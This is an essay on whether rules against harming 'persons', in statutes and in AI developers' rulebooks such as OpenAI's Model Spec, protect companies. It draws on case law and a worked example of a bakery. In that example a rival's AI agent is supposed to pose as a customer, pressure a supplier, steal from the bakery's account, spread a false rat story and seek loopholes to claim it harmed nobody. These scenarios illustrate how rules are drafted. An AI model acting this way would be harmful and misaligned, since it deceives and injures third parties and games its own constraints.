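# Corporations and Other Legal Persons under Rules against Harming Persons

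## What a legal person is, and how rules against harm are worded

A legal person is anything that the law treats as able to hold rights or duties in its own name. A human being is called a natural person. Any other legal person is a juridical person, such as a company, a university, a city council, some states, and in some countries a river or a Hindu idol. Some lawyers use "legal person" only for the non-human kind. The wider sense is more useful here because it gives one term for everything that can own property, owe money or go to court.

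Different kinds of legal person have different rights. A company can own a factory and sue a debtor, but it cannot marry or vote. Which entities count as legal persons also varies by jurisdiction, even within the United Kingdom. A Scottish partnership is a legal person separate from its partners, but an ordinary English partnership is not.

The word "person" also appears in rules against harm, including those in criminal codes, professional ethics and the written rules that AI developers now give their systems. Someone who writes "never deceive a person" is probably picturing a human being, but a lawyer may read "person" to include a bank. The rule would then protect far more than its author had in mind. If "person" means only human beings, the rule may allow a charity or a family firm to be treated in ways the author would never have wanted to permit.

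### What incorporation does

Incorporation is the legal step that creates a company, usually when its founders file documents with a public registrar. From then on the company, not its founders, owns the property of the business and makes the contracts. An unpaid supplier sues the company, and the company sues a customer who fails to pay. Shareholders normally stand to lose only what they paid or promised for their shares. Lawyers call this limited liability.

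The classic authority is the House of Lords' *Salomon v. Salomon & Co Ltd [1897] AC 22*, decided by what was then Britain's highest court. Aron Salomon had for many years run a profitable business of his own, making boots and trading leather. In July 1892 he formed a company to take it over. The Companies Act 1862 required seven members, so Salomon, his wife, a daughter and four sons took one share each. Salomon then took 20,000 more, which left the rest of the family with six shares out of 20,007. The company paid part of the price of the business with £10,000 of debentures, which are acknowledgements of debt, here secured on the company's assets. Salomon was now the company's managing director, the owner of nearly all of it, and its main secured creditor.

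Trade soon declined, which one of Salomon's sons blamed on a series of strikes in the boot industry. Salomon had borrowed £5,000 from Edmund Broderip with the debentures as security, and when the interest payments stopped, Broderip went to court. The company went into liquidation. Paying Broderip's claim would leave about £1,055, which Salomon claimed as the person entitled to the debentures. The unsecured creditors, who were owed £7,733, would get nothing.

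The lower courts found against Salomon. The trial judge held that the company was merely his agent, an alias under which he traded, and that he had to cover its debts. The Court of Appeal instead saw the company as his trustee and the arrangement as a scheme that Parliament never meant to allow. The House of Lords reversed them. Lord Halsbury, the Lord Chancellor, thought the lower courts' reasoning was contradictory. He reasoned that if the company existed in law, the business belonged to it and no longer to Salomon. Nothing can act as an agent unless it exists, and once the company existed, its debts were its own. Neither Salomon's motives nor the size of his holding mattered, because the Act set no condition about either. Lord Macnaghten, as the law firm Skrine summarises him, held that a company is at law a different person altogether from the people who sign its founding document.

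This was hard on the creditors, but Lord Watson answered that they could have looked up the debentures and shareholdings, and that a creditor who does not take the trouble must bear the consequences. He added that if the company had not existed in law, the seven family members would have been joint traders, each liable for all the debts.

Part of the case bears directly on rules against deception. The liquidator argued that Salomon had cheated the company itself by selling it the business for over £8,200 more than the business was worth. The trial judge thought the price exorbitant, but he, Halsbury and Watson all concluded that nobody had defrauded the company, because every shareholder knew the terms. The judges assumed that a company can be defrauded, and they decided whether this one had been by looking at what its shareholders knew.

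Philosophers disagree about what a corporation is beyond the people in it. *Salomon* does not settle the question, because the House of Lords was interpreting a statute.

### Why most trusts are not persons

In common-law systems, which descend from England's, an ordinary trust is a relationship, not a legal person. One party, the trustee, owns property and must use it for the benefit of others, the beneficiaries. A trust can look much like a company, with a name, assets and someone in charge, but it is the trustee who signs the contracts and appears in court. If a family trust owes a builder money, the builder sues the trustee.

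Some legislatures have changed this. In Delaware, founders can create a statutory trust by filing a certificate with the state. State legislation makes the trust a separate legal entity that can sue in its own name. Many American investment funds take this form. One trust may therefore be a legal person while another with the same assets and beneficiaries is not, because only the first was created by a filing under such a statute.

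This difference is awkward for anyone drafting a rule against harming persons. Someone who cheats the ordinary trust cheats the trustee and, through the trustee, the beneficiaries. In law, someone who cheats the Delaware trust also cheats the trust itself. It is hard to believe that this alone makes the second act morally worse.

### The three parts of a prohibition

A prohibition binds someone, forbids some act, and protects some class of beings or things from that act. In "no employee may lie to a customer", the rule binds employees, the forbidden act is lying, and customers are the protected class. (American discrimination law uses "protected class" for groups such as races and religions, which is a different idea.)

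Drafters often use a single noun for the third part, or forget it. Lord Watson complained of this in *Salomon*, where the liquidator had alleged fraud without making clear whether the victim was the company and its members or the outsiders who traded with it. Watson remarked that very different considerations might apply to the two cases.

The subject here is the protected class. The other two parts matter when they change who or what is protected. For example, a rule against wounding protects only what has a body, whatever noun follows the verb.

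The stricter a rule against harm is, the more it matters exactly whom the rule protects. A side constraint, a term the philosopher Robert Nozick introduced in the 1970s, is a limit on action that an agent may not trade off against good results. Someone under a side constraint against lying may not tell one lie to prevent five. If a rule only requires an agent to weigh harms, and nobody is sure whether companies count, the agent can give a company's losses a small weight, and a mistake about that weight will usually be small. A side constraint doesn't allow this compromise, because it either forbids harming the company whatever the benefit elsewhere or gives the company no protection at all.

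### How OpenAI words its rules

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public rulebook for its AI models. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it the company's "formal framework for model behavior". It is a useful example because OpenAI was not writing about corporations, so whom its rules protect depends on whatever wording came naturally.

The October 2025 version of OpenAI (2025) used several such phrases within a few pages. One of the company's stated goals was to prevent its models from causing "serious harm to users or others". The word "others" has no clear limit and could include a company or, on a generous reading, a river. The next goal was to protect one company by name, OpenAI itself, from "legal and reputational harm".

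These were goals, which OpenAI warned were too broad to determine what a model should do in complicated cases. It described its strictest rules, those at "root" level, in narrower terms. No user or developer can override a root rule, and when two of them conflict the model should default to inaction, so they closely resemble side constraints. OpenAI explained that most of them are prohibitions. Some of these guard against catastrophe, some protect the chain of command (the ranking that determines whose instructions prevail), and the rest are aimed at behaviour that could "cause direct physical harm to people" or "violate laws".

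The phrase about physical harm does not cover companies, both because "people" ordinarily means human beings and because a company has no body to injure. Fraud, theft, arson and computer intrusion are generally crimes whether the victim is a human being or a firm, so the phrase about laws protects companies from them. A model that empties a firm's bank account has therefore broken a root rule even though it has not physically hurt anyone.

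But protection gained this way extends only as far as the applicable statute, so it varies with the country whose law governs the case. It also covers only injuries that some law forbids, and many ways of hurting a business are lawful.

The wording has since changed. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record updates in December 2025 and August 2026, both largely about teenagers. On October 29, 2026, OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a bigger revision, built around five values. The foundation is faithfulness to what people intend, and the other four are care, honesty and transparency, minimizing harm, and support for human agency. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), minimizing harm now means respecting firm safety boundaries and considering the foreseeable consequences of what a model does, a description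 with no mention of who might be harmed. Care includes attending to the circumstances of "those affected", which could be almost anyone. But the firm limits that users and developers cannot change are described more narrowly in Constantin's *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (2026), which says OpenAI keeps them only where it needs them to protect people.

The closest comparison of the old and new texts is Mowshowitz's (2026) *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*. The red lines, which concern matters such as weapons of mass destruction and mass surveillance, are unchanged. But OpenAI now describes the root level's purpose differently, with less stress on preventing physical harm and more on "exposing private personal information or violating applicable laws". Mowshowitz thinks this is a change for the worse, though he grants that most of the key elements are present in both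 versions. Companies gain little from the mention of personal information, which, like physical injury, mostly concerns human beings. The root rules already protected companies mainly through the law, and the new wording makes the law more prominent.

A less conspicuous edit may matter as much to third parties. In September 2025 OpenAI had added a principle on side effects, under which a model should minimize and disclose irreversible actions and prefer the less disruptive course. Such a principle protects anyone the model's actions might affect, whatever their legal status. Mowshowitz notes that the new version lowers it from root level to user level, where the user can explicitly override it. The practical difference may be small, given what users could already authorise. Another addition is that the model should not get round a restriction by delegating the task or acting indirectly.

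OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the Spec, so its wording is good evidence of what the company wants but weaker evidence of how the models behave.

Some legal scholars would rely on the law even more by building law-following AI, meaning AI agents designed to refuse to follow illegal orders or use illegal means. Such an agent would adopt all of the law's protected classes, including companies wherever a law protects them.

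### The bakery

A bakery that is a limited company can serve as an example. One woman owns all the shares. Most company statutes now let one person form a company alone, whereas Salomon needed six relatives to join him as shareholders. The bakery has forty paid employees, and a bank has lent it the money for its ovens. As in *Salomon*, the ovens and the debt belong to the company, not to the owner.

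A rival chain of bread shops uses an AI agent. The agent's only side constraint, set by its developer, is that it must not "harm, deceive or coerce any person". The chain's manager tells the agent to win the bakery's customers.

The agent could do this in many ways. It could undercut the bakery's bread prices or offer the head baker a better job. It could write to the bakery posing as a hotel looking for a supplier, to learn what the bakery charges its largest buyers. It could tell the flour mill that the chain will take its orders elsewhere unless the mill stops supplying the bakery. If the agent does well enough, the bakery company may close. The owner's shares would then be worthless, the employees would be looking for work, and the bank might not get all of its money back.

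Not counting the customers and the mill, the law recognizes 43 affected persons: the owner, the 40 employees, the bank and the bakery company. Forty-one of them are human beings. The agent's rule uses the word "person" without defining it.

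## The view that "person" should keep its legal meaning

Readers could give "person" in the bread chain's rule the meaning that legislatures already use. The rule would then protect companies, partnerships and associations as well as human beings, unless its wording shows that the author intended a narrower meaning.

The arguments for keeping the legal meaning are mostly practical. The statutory definition is public, so a developer, a customer and a bakery owner can look it up without guessing what the drafter had in mind. Courts have tested it for well over a century on facts that no drafter would have foreseen. It also protects firms from obvious wrongs without further drafting. Under England's Theft Act 1968, for example, a thief takes property belonging to another, and property belongs to "any person" who possesses it or has rights in it, so Parliament did not need to add that shops and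 banks can be victims of theft. For fraud and blackmail, Parliament referred to loss to "another", which also covers firms.

A wider argument concerns where an AI system's constraints should come from. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents should obey the law as a side constraint on their loyalty to whoever they work for, at least in high-stakes settings such as government. The alternative it considers is for developers to choose a set of ethical limits, but they are a small and unrepresentative group, and people who don't share their politics have reason to object to their choices. In a republic the law has more legitimacy than any rival source of values, because elected legislators pass it and independent judges check it. People also agree much more about what counts as law than about what counts as sound ethics. Legal rules tend to be clearer,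 and there is an established way to settle disputes over their meaning.

The proposal from O'Keefe and his co-authors is about obeying the law, and it does not settle whom the word "person" should protect. A developer wrote the bakery agent's rule, so extending their argument to it requires assuming that if legislatures and courts are the best source of constraints, they are also the best source of the vocabulary in which other people write constraints. That seems reasonable, but the extended argument is weaker than the original because no legislature has voted on what "person" means in a company's rulebook.

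### The default definitions

In the United States, the default legal meaning of "person" comes from the Dictionary Act, which Congress passed in 1871. In any Act of Congress, "unless the context indicates otherwise", the words "person" and "whoever" include corporations, partnerships, associations and several similar bodies, "as well as individuals", according to the current text in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *United States Code* (2022). *Hobby Lobby and the Dictionary Act* (Barnet, 2014) reports that one of the bill's supporters told the House its purpose was to avoid "prolixity and tautology". Congress's drafting offices still tell their lawyers to keep the definitions in mind, and the Senate's manual describes the definition of "person" as especially useful.

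Britain and India have similar rules. Under the UK's Interpretation Act 1978, "person" includes "a body of persons corporate or unincorporate", unless the contrary intention appears. India's General Clauses Act 1897 extends the word to any company, association or body of individuals, incorporated or not, unless the subject or context conflicts with that reading.

All three definitions are wider than the class of legal persons. An ordinary English partnership is not a legal person, but it is a body of persons, so it counts as a "person" when Parliament uses the word. Anyone who adopts the statutory meaning must therefore include clubs and partnerships as well as companies. The American list mentions neither trusts nor governments. The word "include" means the list is not exhaustive, but American courts usually presume that "person" excludes the government itself.

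### How context overrides the default

The fullest American discussion of the exception is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Rowland v. California Men's Colony* (1993). The warden of a California prison had set up an advisory council, elected by inmates, to relay their complaints and his decisions. In 1989 the council sued prison officers for ending free tobacco for poor inmates. It asked to sue *in forma pauperis* (without paying court fees in advance). A federal statute allowed this for "a person" who swore that he could not pay. The council had no money because the warden had forbidden it to hold any.

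The court of appeals reasoned that the council was an association and therefore a person under the Dictionary Act. The Supreme Court reversed by five votes to four. Justice Souter, writing for the majority, read "context" narrowly to mean the text around the word and the text of related statutes, but not the debates in Congress. He read "indicates" more broadly, so that a court may set aside the Act's default definition even when applying it would not produce an absurdity.

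Souter found four indications that Congress meant human beings:

- A judge "may" ask a lawyer to help a person who cannot afford one. Congress evidently expected some of these people to represent themselves, and an association can appear in federal court only through a lawyer.
- The statute required an allegation of "poverty", which in its primary sense is a human condition.
- It also required an affidavit, a sworn statement. An association cannot take an oath or go to prison for perjury.
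- Congress gave no test of when an association is too poor to pay. The usual test was whether a person could pay and still afford the necessities of life, which an association does not need. Nor did Congress explain when a judge should look past the association to its members' money.

Justice Thomas wrote the main dissent. He argued that an association can sue, swear an affidavit through an officer and run out of money, and that this should have settled the case. He pointed out that English speakers often call organizations poor. He thought Congress should weigh the majority's practical concerns, and that the majority had read the exception so broadly that it defeated the rule. Justice Kennedy joined the dissent but thought it proper to ask whether the broad definition would work in practice. He believed it would in this case.

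Thomas also listed statutes in which the context plainly excludes organizations, including those on kidnapping, sexual assault, drunk driving, marriage and jury duty. In several of them the verb alone rules out organizations, since a partnership, for example, cannot be kidnapped.

The majority had to explain some earlier cases in which the Court had applied the default meaning even though it fit the statute poorly. In the most striking, *Wilson v. Omaha Indian Tribe* (1979), the Court read "white person" to include corporations in a statute that put the burden of proof on a "white person" in certain property disputes with Native Americans. Otherwise a white landholder could have escaped the burden by incorporating. Souter distinguished the case on the ground that leaving organizations out of the fee statute would not defeat the statute's purpose, because poor individuals would still get help.

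The second case shows that even an express definition has limits. A trade association of AT&T's competitors asked the Federal Communications Commission, the telecoms regulator, for records of an investigation into AT&T. The Freedom of Information Act requires agencies to release records on request, but it exempts law-enforcement records whose release would unjustifiably invade "personal privacy". The Act defines "person" to include corporations. AT&T argued that "personal" must therefore include them, and the court of appeals agreed.

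The Supreme Court unanimously rejected the argument in *FCC v. AT&T*. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Supreme Court Rejects Argument that Corporations Have "Personal Privacy" Interests* (2011), Chief Justice Roberts observed that an adjective can mean something very different from its noun; for example, "crabbed" handwriting has little to do with crabs. People often use "personal" to mean the opposite of business-related, as when they separate personal from business expenses. The phrase "personal privacy" suggests human concerns. AT&T still had some protection under a separate exemption for commercial and financial information, which the Commission had already used to withhold some of the records.

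*Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* concerned the word "individual" rather than "person". Palestinian Authority intelligence officers arrested Azzam Rahim, an American citizen, while he was visiting the West Bank in 1995. Willamette Law Online's *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012) reports that he was imprisoned, tortured and eventually killed. His relatives sued the Authority and the Palestine Liberation Organization under the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991, which allows suits against "an individual" who commits torture under a foreign nation's authority.

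In *Mohamad v. Palestinian Authority* (2012), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously held that "individual" means only a natural person. Justice Sotomayor relied on ordinary usage and on the Dictionary Act, where Congress had listed individuals separately from corporations. Congress had also used "individual" for the victim of torture, who can only be a human being, and it would be odd for the word to change meaning within a sentence. The ruling concerns who can be sued, not who is protected, but it is relevant to drafting both kinds of provision. An author who wants to protect only human beings can write "individual", and American courts will usually read it that way.

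In *Burwell v. Hobby Lobby* (2014), the Supreme Court applied the default meaning of "person", which includes corporations, to the Religious Freedom Restoration Act of 1993. The Act limits the government's power to burden "a person's exercise of religion". Hobby Lobby, a chain of craft shops owned by a Christian family, relied on the Act to challenge federal health-insurance rules that required its staff health plan to cover contraception, including methods to which the family objected on religious grounds.

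Barnet compared how five federal courts of appeals had approached the question. Two ruled for the companies. One of them treated the Dictionary Act as nearly decisive, and the other found nothing in the religious freedom statute that made the Act's definition a poor fit. A third court began with the Act but also considered legislative history, which *Rowland* had excluded from "context", and ruled against the companies. The remaining two avoided the Act. One insisted on reading "person" together with "exercise of religion", and the other concluded that a secular, for-profit company cannot exercise religion.

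The Supreme Court ruled for Hobby Lobby by five votes to four. Justice Alito found nothing in the statute to displace the default meaning of "person". The government had conceded that a nonprofit corporation could be a person under the statute, and he saw no reading of the word that would include nonprofits but exclude businesses. He added that the law gives corporations rights in order to protect the people behind them. Justice Ginsburg wrote in dissent that exercising religion is something natural persons do. Only Justice Sotomayor joined her on that point. The other two dissenters thought the claim failed anyway and did not decide the question.

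### A test drawn from the cases

No court applies these rulings as a fixed checklist, but together they suggest five questions, in roughly this order:

1. Did the author define the word? If so, the definition governs, though *AT&T* is a warning against stretching it to related words.
2. Can anyone do the forbidden act to an organization? It is possible to defraud a company but not to wound one.
3. What do the neighbouring words suggest? "Poverty" and "he" counted against the prisoners' council, and a switch between "person" and "individual" usually means something.
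4. Would the broad reading work? A court that includes organizations may find that it has no way to apply the rest of the rule to them.
5. Would the narrow reading defeat the rule's purpose, as it would have done in *Omaha*?

The later questions are more contentious. Thomas would have given the fourth almost no weight, and the fifth makes it easy for judges to find the purpose they prefer. The second can also be hard, as in *Hobby Lobby*, where the justices disagreed about whether a business can exercise religion.

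### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is a good place to try the test because its wording varies. Most of its bans use the term "natural person", so they protect human beings. These include the bans on social scoring, predicting crime purely from someone's profile, inferring emotions at work or school, and sorting people by biometric data to deduce such things as their race or religion.

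The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 confirm this for the bans on social scoring and crime prediction. Scoring a legal entity is in principle outside the first ban, and assessing the risk that a company will commit an offence is in principle outside the second. However, a company's score may count as scoring its staff if it combines assessments of their behaviour or personality and directly affects them. The guidelines do not bind courts, but here they follow the text closely.

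The ban on manipulation is a harder case. It covers AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort the behaviour of "a person or a group of persons" in a way likely to cause significant harm to "that person, another person or group of persons". The word "natural" does not appear before "person", and the Act does not define "person". Where the legislators clearly wanted to include companies, as in the definition of an AI provider, they wrote "natural or legal person".

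The second question in the test has two answers here, because "person" refers both to whoever is manipulated and to whoever is harmed. The manipulated person is almost certainly human, because the ban refers to techniques that operate beyond a person's consciousness, and a company has no consciousness. But the person harmed could be a company. If an AI system manipulates an accounts clerk into sending her employer's money to a swindler, the clerk may lose nothing while the employer loses a great deal.

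The article uses "natural person" elsewhere, which suggests that plain "person" is wider. But the next ban, on exploiting people's vulnerabilities, begins with "a natural person" and continues with "that person or another person", so the legislators may have dropped "natural" only for brevity. Including companies would be workable because their losses are easy to count. As for purpose, the Act's preamble mentions harm to financial interests, but the guidelines explain this ban in terms of individual autonomy and well-being. The better reading is probably that the ban requires a human target but also covers harm to legal persons, though only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the question.

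### The bakery's money

The same questions are easier to answer for the bread chain's agent. Its developer defined no terms, so the default applies and the bakery company is a person. The verbs also fit a company: it can lose money, the judges in *Salomon* assumed that it can be defrauded, and companies regularly ask courts to release them from contracts they signed under pressure. The only neighbouring word that matters is "any", which favours a wide reading. The count of affected persons therefore stays at 43.

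Leaving companies out of "person" would not make the rule more workable. If winning a customer from the bakery counts as harming it, the agent cannot do its job. The same problem arises if the rule protects only human beings, because the bakery's owner also loses money when a competitor sells cheaper bread. Whoever wrote the rule would have to settle what "harm" means under any definition of "person".

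The legal reading is most useful where no human being is an obvious victim. Suppose the agent obtains the bakery's banking password and moves £20,000 out of its account overnight, without threatening or injuring anyone. If the company is a person, the agent has harmed it and broken its rule. If only human beings count, the agent has broken the rule only if some human being is worse off. That may not be the owner, because if the company was already insolvent, her shares may have been worthless before the theft. The loss then falls largely on the bank, which is another company, so the agent would have to consider whether the bank's shareholders are worse off. An agent looking for a loophole could use this difficulty to argue that it harmed nobody.

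### A rulebook without a court

The main objection is that the default yields to context, and a developer's rulebook has no court to decide when it should. Of the four Supreme Court cases, only *Hobby Lobby* applied the default to include a company. Those cases are unrepresentative, since the disputes that reach the Supreme Court are hard ones and nobody litigates whether a shop can be the victim of theft. But an AI agent will also meet hard cases, with less to go on. Congress employs professional drafters who know the Dictionary Act and choose between "person" and "individual" with some care, while the bakery agent has one sentence from a developer who may never have considered the distinction.

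Even with all that context, judges disagree. Barnet found that courts had treated the Dictionary Act as anything from a last resort to a presumptive guide. A higher court can settle such disagreements, which is one of the advantages O'Keefe and his co-authors claimed for law. A developer who uses legal terms without courts to interpret them loses that advantage.

Defenders of this view reply that models can be taught interpretive methods. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that language models can already read statutes in ordinary language, without anyone translating them into code. On LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tasks, GPT-4 applied rules to facts correctly 82.2 percent of the time, although models recalled the rules themselves correctly only 59.2 percent of the time. These results are old, and current models are far more capable. Researchers have also begun to test interpretive instructions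 on ambiguously worded AI rules.

When the law is unclear, O'Keefe and his co-authors discuss having an agent predict how a court would decide. They worry that an agent relying on its own judgment might reach radically unorthodox conclusions and act on them. The agent's prediction should not count on bribing the judge or hiding the evidence. American federal courts make a similar prediction when they have to apply a state's law on a point that the state's highest court has not yet decided. An agent could interpret its developer's rule in the same way, by predicting how a court would read the rule if a legislature had enacted it.

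This answers part of the objection. A shared method would make an agent's readings more predictable, and people could check its reasoning against published cases. But a method cannot reveal a purpose that the developer never formed. It also provides no way to appeal a reading, and thousands of copies of one model may make the same mistake at once. O'Keefe and his co-authors raise a related concern, that a single judge's ruling might change the behaviour of all law-following agents. They suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country.

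A developer can remove much of the uncertainty more easily. Barnet wants courts to presume strongly that the Dictionary Act's definitions apply, so that context rarely overrides them. She takes *Rowland* as her model, which is a generous reading of a case where context did override the definition, but her proposal suits a rulebook well. The developer would write the definition into the text (the British one is nine words long) and tell the agent to depart from it only when a sentence would otherwise make no sense, as with a rule against kidnapping.

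## The view that only human beings are protected in their own right

A developer might instead intend "person" in the bread chain's rule to mean only human beings. On this view, a firm matters only because of the people whose lives it affects. Supporters of this view still think it is wrong for an agent to rob a company, but only because of what the theft does to owners, lenders, employees and customers. They think that an agent that has considered the effects on all of these people does not also need to consider harm to the company itself.

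The argument for the view has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Only something that can fare well or badly can suffer harm.
2. A firm has no welfare beyond the welfare of its people.
3. So harm to a firm is harm to those people, or to no one.

The first premise separates harm from damage. A driver who wrecks a car damages it but does not harm it, because nothing goes well or badly for a car. The second premise is more contentious. In its favour, a firm has no experiences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Group Rights* quotes the philosopher George Rainbolt, who writes that groups contain sentient individuals but "do not themselves feel anything". People often call a business healthy or ailing, which counts against the premise, but a defender can reply that a lawnmower may also run badly without being badly off. Philosophers who think that organizations have their own beliefs and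 aims are less likely to accept this reply.

"Its people" has to mean everyone the firm affects. If it meant only shareholders and staff, the conclusion would leave out the bank's investors and the people who buy the bread.

Some who accept the argument would protect more than human beings. Macklem and Gardner (2006) point out in *Value, Interest, and Well-Being* that Jeremy Bentham thought counting only human lives was too narrow and wanted to count all sentient beings, meaning those that can feel. The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit also include sentient animals. This wider version protects the bakery's cat for its own sake, so the agent may not poison it. It still does not protect the bakery company for its own sake, because the company cannot feel.

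### Theories of the corporation

*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026) describes two old legal theories that lend support to this view. The fiction theory treats a company as something the state made up for legal purposes. In 1819 the U.S. Supreme Court called the corporation an "artificial being, invisible, intangible, and existing only in contemplation of law". The aggregate theory treats a company as a group of human beings who have agreed to act as one for convenience, so that its name is shorthand for their private arrangements. A third theory, realism, however, holds that companies acquire interests and identities of their own.

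Neither the fiction theory nor the aggregate theory of companies settles whom a rule should protect. If a company is a legal fiction, there is nothing in it to hurt, and if it is an aggregate of people, whoever hurts it hurts them. Justice Alito reasoned much like an aggregate theorist in *Hobby Lobby*, yet he gave a company religious rights to protect the family that owned it.

Scolnicov (2022), in *Lifelike and lifeless in law*, argues that the choice of theory makes no difference. Even if companies are real entities, people create them for a purpose, and they are never more than a means to it, whereas human beings have inherent worth. A human right can override what would be useful to society, so Scolnicov finds it illogical to give one to something that exists only to be useful. She mentions a company's privacy right that prevailed over the enforcement of employee safety laws. She accepts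 that companies may need lesser rights, such as contractual rights. Her concern also applies to side constraints, since they too resist trade-offs.

### Cohen, Rönnegard and Raz

In "Transcendental Nonsense and the Functional Approach" (1935), the American lawyer Felix Cohen made the best-known attack on treating companies as things. *Where is Felix Cohen When We Need Him?* (Hasnas, 2010) quotes the article at length. Cohen criticized how New York's highest court decided whether a Pennsylvania company could be sued in New York. The judges asked where the company was, and concluded that it had come into New York because it kept an office there. Cohen objected, "Nobody has ever seen a corporation," and accused the court of having "thingified" one. He thought the judges should have compared the difficulty for injured people of suing far from home with the burden on companies of defending themselves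 in many states. He wanted lawyers to drop any concept they could not translate into facts of experience.

Cohen was writing about where to sue and did not address whom the law should protect. His method could even favour a rule that protects companies, if that rule worked well. Waldron (2000), in *"Transcendental nonsense" and system in the law*, defends the technical vocabulary that Cohen mocked, arguing that it shows how the parts of the law fit together.

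Hasnas applies Cohen's method to whether corporations can bear moral blame. He argues that nobody can punish a corporation, because there is nothing there to absorb the punishment. Consumers bear a fine if the firm can raise its prices, employees bear it if the firm can cut labour costs, and otherwise shareholders do. Most of these people did nothing wrong. Hasnas is writing about punishment, but a loss that an AI agent caused a corporation would spread in the same way.

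In *How Autonomy Alone Debunks Corporate Moral Agency* (2013), David Rönnegard rejects the idea that a company can bear moral responsibility distinct from that of its members. Manuel Velasquez, an earlier critic of the idea, had argued that companies cannot really act or form intentions. Rönnegard thinks a simpler argument is enough, namely that companies lack autonomy and so can have neither autonomous intentions nor autonomous actions. He expanded the case in *The Fallacy of Corporate Moral Agency* (2015).

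Even if Rönnegard is right that companies have no moral responsibility, it doesn't follow that nobody can harm them. A newborn baby has no moral responsibility either, and a rule against harm should protect babies. Rönnegard's critique does weaken one argument on the other side. In 1979 the philosopher Peter French argued that because companies can act intentionally, they are "full-fledged moral persons" with the rights of other moral persons. French later gave up this claim.

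Joseph Raz's humanistic principle, set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), provides a more direct foundation. It holds that whatever makes anything good or bad comes ultimately from its actual or possible contribution to human life and its quality. Yet Raz also wrote that artificial persons such as corporations can hold rights. The two claims are compatible because the principle concerns the ultimate reason for a rule, not which entities the rule mentions. List and Pettit would likewise give organizations rights, but only those that benefit individuals. Haksar, in *Collective rights and the value of groups* (1998), holds that a group's rights may be more than the sum of its members' rights and still be justified by individuals' interests.

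A developer who accepts Raz's principle can therefore either leave firms out of the rule and instruct the agent to look for the people behind them, or protect firms as a convenient way of protecting people.

### Laws that protect only natural persons

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) does not protect companies. Its stated purpose, in Article 1, is to protect natural persons, and it defines personal data as information about an identified or identifiable natural person. The preamble adds that the regulation does not cover data about dead people or about legal persons, such as a company's name, legal form and contact details.

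The GDPR normally does not apply when the bread chain's agent collects the bakery company's registered address and total sales, but it does apply to the head baker's payslip and to a work email address that contains her name.

The distinction between legal persons and human beings is less clear when a business is hard to separate from its owners. In 2010, before the GDPR, the EU's Court of Justice considered a law that required governments to publish the names of farms receiving subsidies. It held that a legal person could rely on the EU's fundamental right to data protection only if its official name identified a natural person, as when a farm trades under its owners' surnames.

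The American Convention on Human Rights, a treaty among states in the Americas, also restricts its rights to human beings. Scolnicov reports that the commission overseeing the treaty found that a company had no right to property under it, and that shareholders could not claim the right on the company's behalf. A rule worded this way can therefore leave no one able to complain of a loss. To avoid that, whoever writes the rule has to state that it covers harm to people through a company.

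### Tracing a loss of £1 million

Suppose the bread chain's agent spreads a false story that inspectors found rats in the bakery. Customers stay away, the bakery closes, and a business that was worth £1 million is worth nothing. The company owed the bank £400,000, so the owner's shares had been worth the other £600,000. The bank is also a company, so its loss passes to its own shareholders. With invented figures for everyone else, the result might be:

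| People affected | Gain or loss |
|---|---|
| The bakery's owner | −£600,000 |
| The bank's shareholders | −£400,000 |
| Thirty employees who are out of work for some months | −£200,000 |
| Ten employees whom the chain hires at higher pay | +£50,000 |
| Customers, who now pay more for bread | −£100,000 |
| The chain's shareholders | +£350,000 |
| **Total** | **−£900,000** |

The bakery company has no row of its own because the owner and the bank's shareholders already bear its entire £1 million loss, and a seventh row would count the money twice. English courts have a similar concern about compensating the same loss twice. If a wrongdoer injures a company, a shareholder generally cannot sue for the resulting fall in the value of her shares, because that claim belongs to the company.

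The net loss to human beings is close to the company's loss in this case, but the two can differ. If all forty employees had found better jobs within a week, the human loss would be much smaller. The difference matters in Hasnas's main example. He writes that the indictment of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen, over the conduct of a handful of employees, eliminated 85,000 jobs worldwide. But rival firms took over many of its offices and much of its staff, so the number of people left without work was far below 85,000.

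How bad a loss is also depends on who bears it. Owners of small companies often guarantee their company's loans. If the bakery's owner had done so, the bank could recover its £400,000 from her, perhaps by forcing the sale of her house. The table would still add up to −£900,000, but one woman would have lost £1 million and the bank's many shareholders nothing, which most people would consider worse.

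The importance of a loss also depends on the wealth of the people who bear it. Economists often assume that the value of an extra pound to a person is inversely proportional to what they already have. On that assumption, the £200,000 that the thirty employees lose counts for about as much as £2 million lost by investors who are ten times as rich. An agent that looked only at the company's accounts would miss the harm to the employees, since their lost wages are not among the company's losses.

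An agent that weighs harms against benefits needs all of these figures, but an agent under a side constraint mainly needs to know who loses, because a gain to the chain's shareholders does not entitle the agent to ruin the bakery's owner. (Whether the owner could complain if the chain had simply sold better bread is a separate question.) Here the agent lied to destroy a business and plainly harmed human beings, so it broke its rule whether or not the company counts as a person.

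### Thinly spread losses

The result is less obvious when the victim is a large firm. Suppose an agent takes £1 million from a listed company in which five million people have a stake, most of them through pensions. Each loses 20p, which makes no one's life noticeably worse, and the agent could not name anyone it has harmed. If the rule ignores trivial harms, as any workable rule must, it seems to permit the theft.

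One reply is that small losses add up. The philosopher Jonathan Glover imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people are each about to eat a hundred beans. If each bandit takes one villager's lunch, each obviously harms someone. If each bandit instead takes one bean from every plate, none makes a noticeable difference to anyone, but the villagers still go hungry. Spreading the thefts does not make the bandits innocent, and it would not make thousands of copies of an AI model innocent if each took 20p from the same savers.

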